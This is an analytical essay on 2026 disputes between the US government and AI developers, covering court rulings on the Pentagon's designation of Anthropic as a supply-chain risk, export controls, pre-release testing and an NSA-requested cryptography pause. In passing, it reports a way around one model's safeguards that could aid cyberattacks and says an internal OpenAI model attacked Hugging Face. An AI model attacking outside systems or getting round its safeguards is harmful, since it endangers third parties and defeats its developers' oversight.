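When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not say the model was unsafe or insecure, according to an account that the government did not dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

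These threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation treats a supplier as too dangerous to use, while invoking the act would have implied that the government could not do without Anthropic. Hegseth may have made both threats simply because he wanted Claude without restrictions and thought either might work. That motive would not justify a designation, which the law allows only to reduce a security risk. He chose the designation, so neither court had to decide whether the act lets a government remove a seller's restrictions.

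Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

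Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum that called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

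The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but several civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

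Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government's lawyers answered that the company's revenue had grown that spring. Judge Rita Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended most of the measures on 26 March. But the designation before the Washington court was never suspended, so the growth suggests that a company of Anthropic's size could survive it.

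### Two laws written for saboteurs

The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains had left the military open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. The exclusion must address a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. The department's 2012 instructions described the likely adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

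The secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Department regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The law does not require a warning to the supplier, presumably because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to a warning.

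The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for the agency's work, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The section requires similar written findings but defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

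An agency head using the 2018 law must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. The agency head can postpone both steps if an urgent national security interest requires it, and Hegseth did so. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the decision, while ordinary constitutional claims must start in a district court. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained that this is why Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

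### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law were all unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government may choose its suppliers, but it generally may not punish a company for criticising it. The government had argued that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet.

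The timing does not show whether the government was responding to Amodei's refusal of the term or his criticism of it, because he made both in the same public statement. But Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The department had also worked under the restrictions for two years. Lin also relied on the breadth of the orders, since concern about Claude's behaviour in combat cannot explain a ban on selling it to the army's caterers. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

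She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by branding it a threat and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first hearing its side. The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. If warned, the company could have shown that this was impossible once a model was installed.

Finally, Lin held that the designation broke the 2010 law, because an adversary's sabotage is covert and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped important steps. He did not discuss any less intrusive measures in his letters to congressional committees, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office this job. Even if it had, he was assessing the danger from Anthropic while trying to get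 a better contract from it. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin did not rule for Anthropic on every point. She rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers and found too little evidence that some agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had made final decisions to stop using Claude. She also left the Department of War free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

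### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges in Washington were more cautious from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they reviewed it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

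By the hearing on 19 May, the judges had split. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Law reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Rao.

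The outcome depended heavily on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas reasoned that this manipulates the product's design in a way that denies the user some of its functions. Anthropic argued that the word should imply bad intent, because Congress listed it with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed. It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported.

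Katsas pointed to occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. He also cited the dispute over an overseas operation, which he thought had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

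This is a reasonable concern. If a missile defence system does not respond during an attack, the people it protects are in the same danger whether the programmer was a saboteur or had moral objections. The majority also has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" instead of copying "an adversary" from the 2010 law.

But the majority's reading covers almost every frontier model, because developers routinely train them to refuse some requests. If any deliberate limit on a product counts as manipulation, the words about sabotage and malice add very little to the definition. The secretary could then choose which of many similar suppliers to call a risk.

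Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions falls outside the law's definition of a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not imagined using the law against an American company that was open about its safety restrictions. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's discussions pointed to different threats.

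The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It accepted that prompt notice after the decision, with a chance to contest it, was enough.

The department's claim of urgency seems weak. It excluded Anthropic without a prior hearing while planning to keep using Claude for up to six months, and its negotiator still hoped to sign a contract. The risk of disrupting military work might justify a gradual phase-out, but it doesn't seem to explain why the department could not have spent a week or two of that time hearing Anthropic's answer.

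### How the two rulings compare

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Ban across federal agencies, order to contractors, designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No, because it stated its terms openly and was not an adversary | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse tasks |
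| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, because there was no emergency | Yes, because it came promptly afterwards |
| Result | Measures struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts disagreed about how much Anthropic's influence over its models mattered. Lin gave it little weight because nothing suggested that the department's tests would miss a hidden change in a future version. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

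Much of this difference comes from how far each court deferred to the secretary. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but still wanted an "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Katsas thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and asked whether his fear was reasonable. That standard is much easier to meet, because almost any supplier of a complicated product could change it in ways tests might miss.

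Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws to different orders. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the 2010 law requires an adversary and the 2018 law does not. Neither court can overrule the other. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

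The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Some of the measures Lin reviewed, including the order to contractors, were much broader, which might explain why she saw punishment and the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute. But she also found that the narrower designation under the 2010 law was retaliation. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, and the department's reasons for both came largely from a memorandum by Michael.

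### What remains in force

The Department of War can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it for other customers. A shipbuilder could use Claude to design a ferry, for example, but not a frigate for the US Navy.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it refuses.

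### What a government can do to a supplier

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes and can also ban its contractors from using that supplier's product in their work for the department. It can impose that ban without showing that the supplier meant any harm. It still has to make the written findings the 2018 law requires, but the majority was willing to trust the secretary's judgement on them.

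No law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from trading with Anthropic outside their military work, and Lin's ruling bars agencies from carrying out a ban that punishes speech. But a narrow exclusion can have some of the same effects as a broad one. A contractor with both military and civilian customers may find it cheaper to give up Claude entirely than to prove that no engineer used it on a military project. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

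The government can also do a lot of damage before a court stops it. Lin suspended the broadest orders after 27 days, which is fast for a lawsuit, but by then agencies had cancelled work and customers had started looking for alternatives. Anthropic had enough money and legal help to fight two cases at once. A start-up that got most of its revenue from the Pentagon might have had to accept the department's terms within the first week, even if it would eventually have won in court.

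### What other suppliers learned

Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being legally treated as a "national security threat." Michael welcomed the ruling because he thought it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. Both expected the ruling to affect companies besides Anthropic.

Several trade associations had already told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". After the September ruling, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objected that the decision had widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors with less certainty. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concluded that the government might now use the law against American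 companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. These groups represent or advise contractors, so they have reason to emphasise the danger, but the majority's definition seems to support them.

It is harder to show that the sanctions changed what other AI companies agreed to. By May, eight companies had accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks, and all of them knew what had happened to Anthropic. But they also wanted the contracts, and OpenAI announced a deal on the day the sanctions began. Fear of similar sanctions may have made some less willing to bargain, though none has said so publicly.

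*DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Lin's ruling protects a company that the government punishes for speaking out, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that protection less useful when the company has also refused a contract term, because the department can give the refusal as its reason. A company that refuses privately avoids angering officials in the press but would find it harder to argue that the government was punishing its speech. The safest time to object is probably before the military depends on the product, when the company can decline the contract and the department has no product to remove.

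## How the US government came to influence releases without a licensing law

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms, other officials began to influence when developers released new models and to whom. No federal law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, so these officials relied mostly on agreements and requests. Of the five instruments below, only the export-control letter to Anthropic was legally binding.

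| Instrument | Legal basis | What the government wanted | If the company declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 2024 and May 2026 | The company's consent | Access to new models before release | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Up to 30 days of early access, and a part in choosing trusted partners | No legal penalty |
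| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | A licence before any foreign national used two models | Possible fines and prosecution |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None stated | A limited preview before general release | No stated penalty |
| Request about cryptography research, autumn 2026 | None reported | A pause, or work only by small teams in contact with the NSA | No reported penalty |

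### Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

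Companies can legally refuse to sign these agreements, and testing a model does not give CAISI the power to block its release. The earlier agreements did not provide for making the results public. Developers benefit from the testing because government testers can draw on classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that most company staff cannot see.

The companies also had reason to expect something stricter. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them, and the order President Trump signed a month later took roughly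 that form.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies and cannot by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model. Its text in the Federal Register describes a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the classified threshold for cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If it does, the developer can offer the government early access "for a period of up to 30 days" and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

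The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for another month, everyone else would get the model two months after it was ready. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

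Because the test is classified, a developer may have to approach the government just to learn whether the order covers its model. The agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so they decide how much to explain. They must also protect the developer's secrets, but the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

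The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from citing that section as authority for a licensing scheme. Another provision preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Lawyers advising companies on the order did not treat it as purely optional. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* emphasised that the government had no veto and developers still controlled when they released a model, but the firm also thought the voluntary provisions might become purchasing standards and contract terms over time. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the substantial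 machinery it set up. A company that sells nothing to the government could ignore the order more easily than one seeking another defence contract.

### The export-control letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Over the next three days, US officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. An Amazon researcher had reported it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the information on, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

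The Commerce Department responded with an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, and it often follows them with a public rule. They usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic.

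The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running.

Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not quickly separate them from everyone else, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported. A customer's email address, payment card and location do not establish citizenship. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Ohio would have needed a licence, while an American student in Paris would not. Many customers are companies, and Anthropic may know nothing about their foreign employees. Reddie suggested that a complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made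 the disruption from the order obvious to every customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic had a better option that evening.

Anthropic objected, and at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to express concern about the administration's actions (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

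Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5, while Anthropic and the government knew who the Mythos 5 partners were.

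The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government first worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. The licence requirement was gone, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

### Whether export law covers access to a model

The department's power to send the letter matters because a company that exports without a required licence can face heavy fines and criminal charges. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

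Export law controls goods, software and "technology", which the act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Blueprints for a missile engine are technology because someone can use them to build the engine. The letter did not identify any item that people need Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. It treated the model itself as the controlled technology, which was new. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

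It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's or its cloud provider's computers. In three advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that using software over the internet does not count as an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

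The second ground is also doubtful because the regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, including China and Russia. It does not appear to support a licence requirement for a civilian in Norway.

The government had a case. Reddie thought the department's powers looked broad enough at first glance. Export law already treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". A model that writes a working attack on request might convey much the same knowledge as an expert explaining the attack. Mayer Brown also accepted that, given what was publicly known about the models, the department had some basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them.

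One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the department lifted its restrictions so soon, the courts may never decide in that case whether the directive was lawful. If they don't, another developer that received such a letter would have to comply or risk prosecution without knowing whether the letter was lawful.

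### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, by contrast, showed its three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to the government before release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". General release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's wording shows that officials knew who each partner was, but not that they approved each one. OpenAI would probably have dropped any partner that officials objected to, however. It called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", and it did not want such restrictions to become permanent.

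OpenAI could legally have refused. But it had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's newest products at a few hours' notice, and it could not know whether it would get a similar letter. A two-week preview was a small burden by comparison. It also let OpenAI keep some control over the terms and spared customers from losing a tool they had already started using.

Timing may be an innocent explanation for why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request. Anthropic's models were already on sale when officials heard about the weakness, whereas OpenAI had not yet released its own, so the government had time to ask. Developers seem to have concluded that they should involve the government early. On 21 July, Google said that it too had given the government a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

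### Gold Eagle and the approval of partners

The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws and distribute fixes. In mid-July the administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle may also have been a way to control access to new models. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing anonymous sources, that the clearinghouse would have the White House decide which companies could use them. One source expected that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in releases through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, that any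 testing or meetings are voluntary, and that the companies alone decide the "timing and scope" of releases.

The order's text supports the official more than the anonymous sources. It limits the clearinghouse to finding and fixing flaws, and it has developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners. An approval requirement would go beyond both provisions.

The official's statement is harder to accept after June, when the government listed in an annex the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to narrow the release of GPT-5.6. The statement may be accurate about the law while leaving out how hard it is for a developer to refuse the government. A developer could legally choose its own partners over the government's objection, but it would know what had happened to Anthropic.

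David Sacks attacked the restrictions on different grounds. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. If rivals can match a model within weeks, an American developer that holds it back for a month loses much of its lead, and the delay protects defenders only briefly. But Sacks's argument is weaker for a model with dangerous abilities that nobody else has matched.

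### The August framework and what followed

On 4 August the White House showed companies the evaluation framework that the June order had called for. It has kept the text private, so outsiders rely on accounts from people familiar with it. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition.

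Developers reportedly have to submit a version close to the one they plan to sell. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may also face limits on using it. These limits could matter more than the delay to customers, because developers use unreleased models in their own research, and models inside a company can also cause harm, as when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

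Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. That spares their developers a review, but some smaller companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry US officials most, though Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for a review anyway.

The government does not seem to have taken over the companies' access programmes, as CNBC's source had predicted. Both companies were still admitting applicants on their own criteria in the autumn, and Anthropic involved the government only for its highest tier. Officials keep a separate list of trusted partners who get the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that companies were confused about membership, which it described as possibly one of the most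 sought-after privileges in corporate America.

The government may also have intervened without the public's knowledge. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had publicly acknowledged, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article did not identify the models or explain what rejection involved, so it is unclear whether the developers could have released them anyway. If the article is right, the White House's July claim that companies alone decide on releases was misleading, at least as a description of practice.

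### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages by scrambling them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set up but would take an attacker far too long to solve without a secret key. A mathematical shortcut could make some of those problems solvable. Large quantum computers could eventually provide one, so governments have been preparing, and the US government has already published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

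In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. VandeHei reported that both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

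The NSA then reportedly asked them to slow down. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of reporting by the German site heise and the Financial Times, says the agency wanted the research limited to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

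The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that the NSA urged organisations to move to the post-quantum standards and said, in a statement with two other agencies, that recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

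On 5 December the two companies responded with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, or which systems the weaknesses affected.

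The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They committed to moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, starting with the most critical systems.

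The statement did not announce a pause, and news organisations disagreed about whether there was one. AFP reported that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Reuters reported the next day that all three developers had paused at the NSA's request. Faisal (2026) relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had nearly stopped its work in November. Both accounts could be accurate if the companies were still measuring what new models could do but had stopped trying to develop the weaknesses into attacks.

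In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause might still help if rivals are some months behind and organisations use the time to replace their encryption. But the United States and Britain had been aiming to finish that work by the start of 2031, and few organisations can move as fast as Anthropic or OpenAI, so only a small part of it would get done in a pause of a few months.

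No report identifies a law that would have let the NSA order the companies to stop. The June order provides for testing models and for early access to them, but does not mention halting research. The NSA is now considering firmer rules, according to Reuters. Under those rules, people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government security clearances, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first.

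The last proposal creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes. A flaw that everyone has repaired is worthless for spying, so an agency that hears about a flaw first may be tempted to keep it quiet. In this case the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, but companies and the public would have to trust it to warn them promptly every time.

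### Arbitrary power and the argument from urgency

Critics with very different politics objected to how the government used its influence. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the August arrangement was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute also complained about the lack of standards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In Britain, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described the question of who may use these models as moving quietly out of open politics.

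A rule can be demanding without being arbitrary. If officials published a threshold and always held models for 30 days after they crossed it, a developer could plan around the delay even if it thought the rule excessive. In June, Anthropic could not have known what would trigger an order, what would satisfy the officials who sent it, or whether they would have treated a competitor the same way.

That last doubt was especially serious for Anthropic, which was then suing the government. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling the company out. The evidence for this is thin, and the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, which makes a pretext less likely. But officials had no published standard to cite, so they could not easily prove that they would have sent OpenAI the same letter.

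Defenders of the government's approach can reply that the danger was growing too fast to wait for Congress, which can easily take more than a year to pass a complicated law. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies made a similar prediction in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies could profit from such a warning because they sell cyber defences, which the intelligence agencies do not.

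This reply is fairly convincing for the letter of 12 June, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and even a week of consultation might have been too long if the weakness was as serious as officials believed. It is less convincing for the months that followed, because an agency can publish criteria without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown pointed out that the Commerce Department has a holding category for new technologies, where it could list the technical features that worry it once it has identified them. Just Security suggested that the department could at least issue public guidance on the threat, how a company could address it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

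The administration had time to write rules, since it produced its framework about two months after the June order. It then showed the framework only to selected companies. The administration also caused some of the hurry itself, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that, according to the Congressional Research Service, contained some similar tasks.

Secrecy is easier to defend in the cryptography case, because details of the weaknesses could help attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But the government could have said that it had asked companies to pause their research, on what authority, and for how long, without revealing any mathematics. The argument from urgency also weakens as temporary requests become permanent rules. A requirement that some researchers at private companies hold security clearances could last for decades,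 and Congress would have time to debate it.

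## Whether these companies hold regulatory power

By the end of 2026, Congress had not made any developer a regulator. Whether a developer acts like one depends on whom it is dealing with.

### Four parties and five questions

| | Ordinary user | Security firm refused early access | US Department of War | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer | The developer, with US officials for some models | The seller proposes terms, and the department can reject them | The developer and the US government |
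| Who checks? | The developer's filters and staff | The developer's reviewers | Mostly the department itself | The developer, and US officials when export rules apply |
| Who can impose a cost? | The developer, through a ban | The developer, by refusing access | Both sides, but the department can do more damage | The developer or Washington, by cutting off access |
| Can the party go elsewhere? | Yes, for most purposes | Partly, to a rival's programme or an older model | Yes, to at least three other frontier suppliers | Partly, to a rival or an open-weight model |
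| Can it appeal to an outsider? | Only by suing, with poor prospects | Only by suing, with poor prospects | It can sue, but seldom needs to | No, it can only negotiate |

A developer does everything to an ordinary user that a regulator does, but the punishment is usually mild, because a user Anthropic bans can open an account with Google the same afternoon. The punishment would be much harsher if the leading developers shared lists of banned users.

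A security firm that is refused access has more to lose, since its customers may prefer a competitor that has the model. The developer acts like a licensing board, which publishes requirements, examines evidence and decides who may do a certain kind of work. The resemblance was weak in April, when Anthropic simply picked its Glasswing partners. Publishing criteria later made the process fairer, but also more like regulation. The developer has more control over the firms it admits than over those it refuses, because it monitors their work and can expel them.

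Anthropic had much less power over the Department of War because it could neither monitor Claude Gov nor switch it off. It was mostly a seller with firm terms. A smaller country's defence ministry that rented a hosted model could be far more exposed, as Ukraine's forces were when they depended on Starlink.

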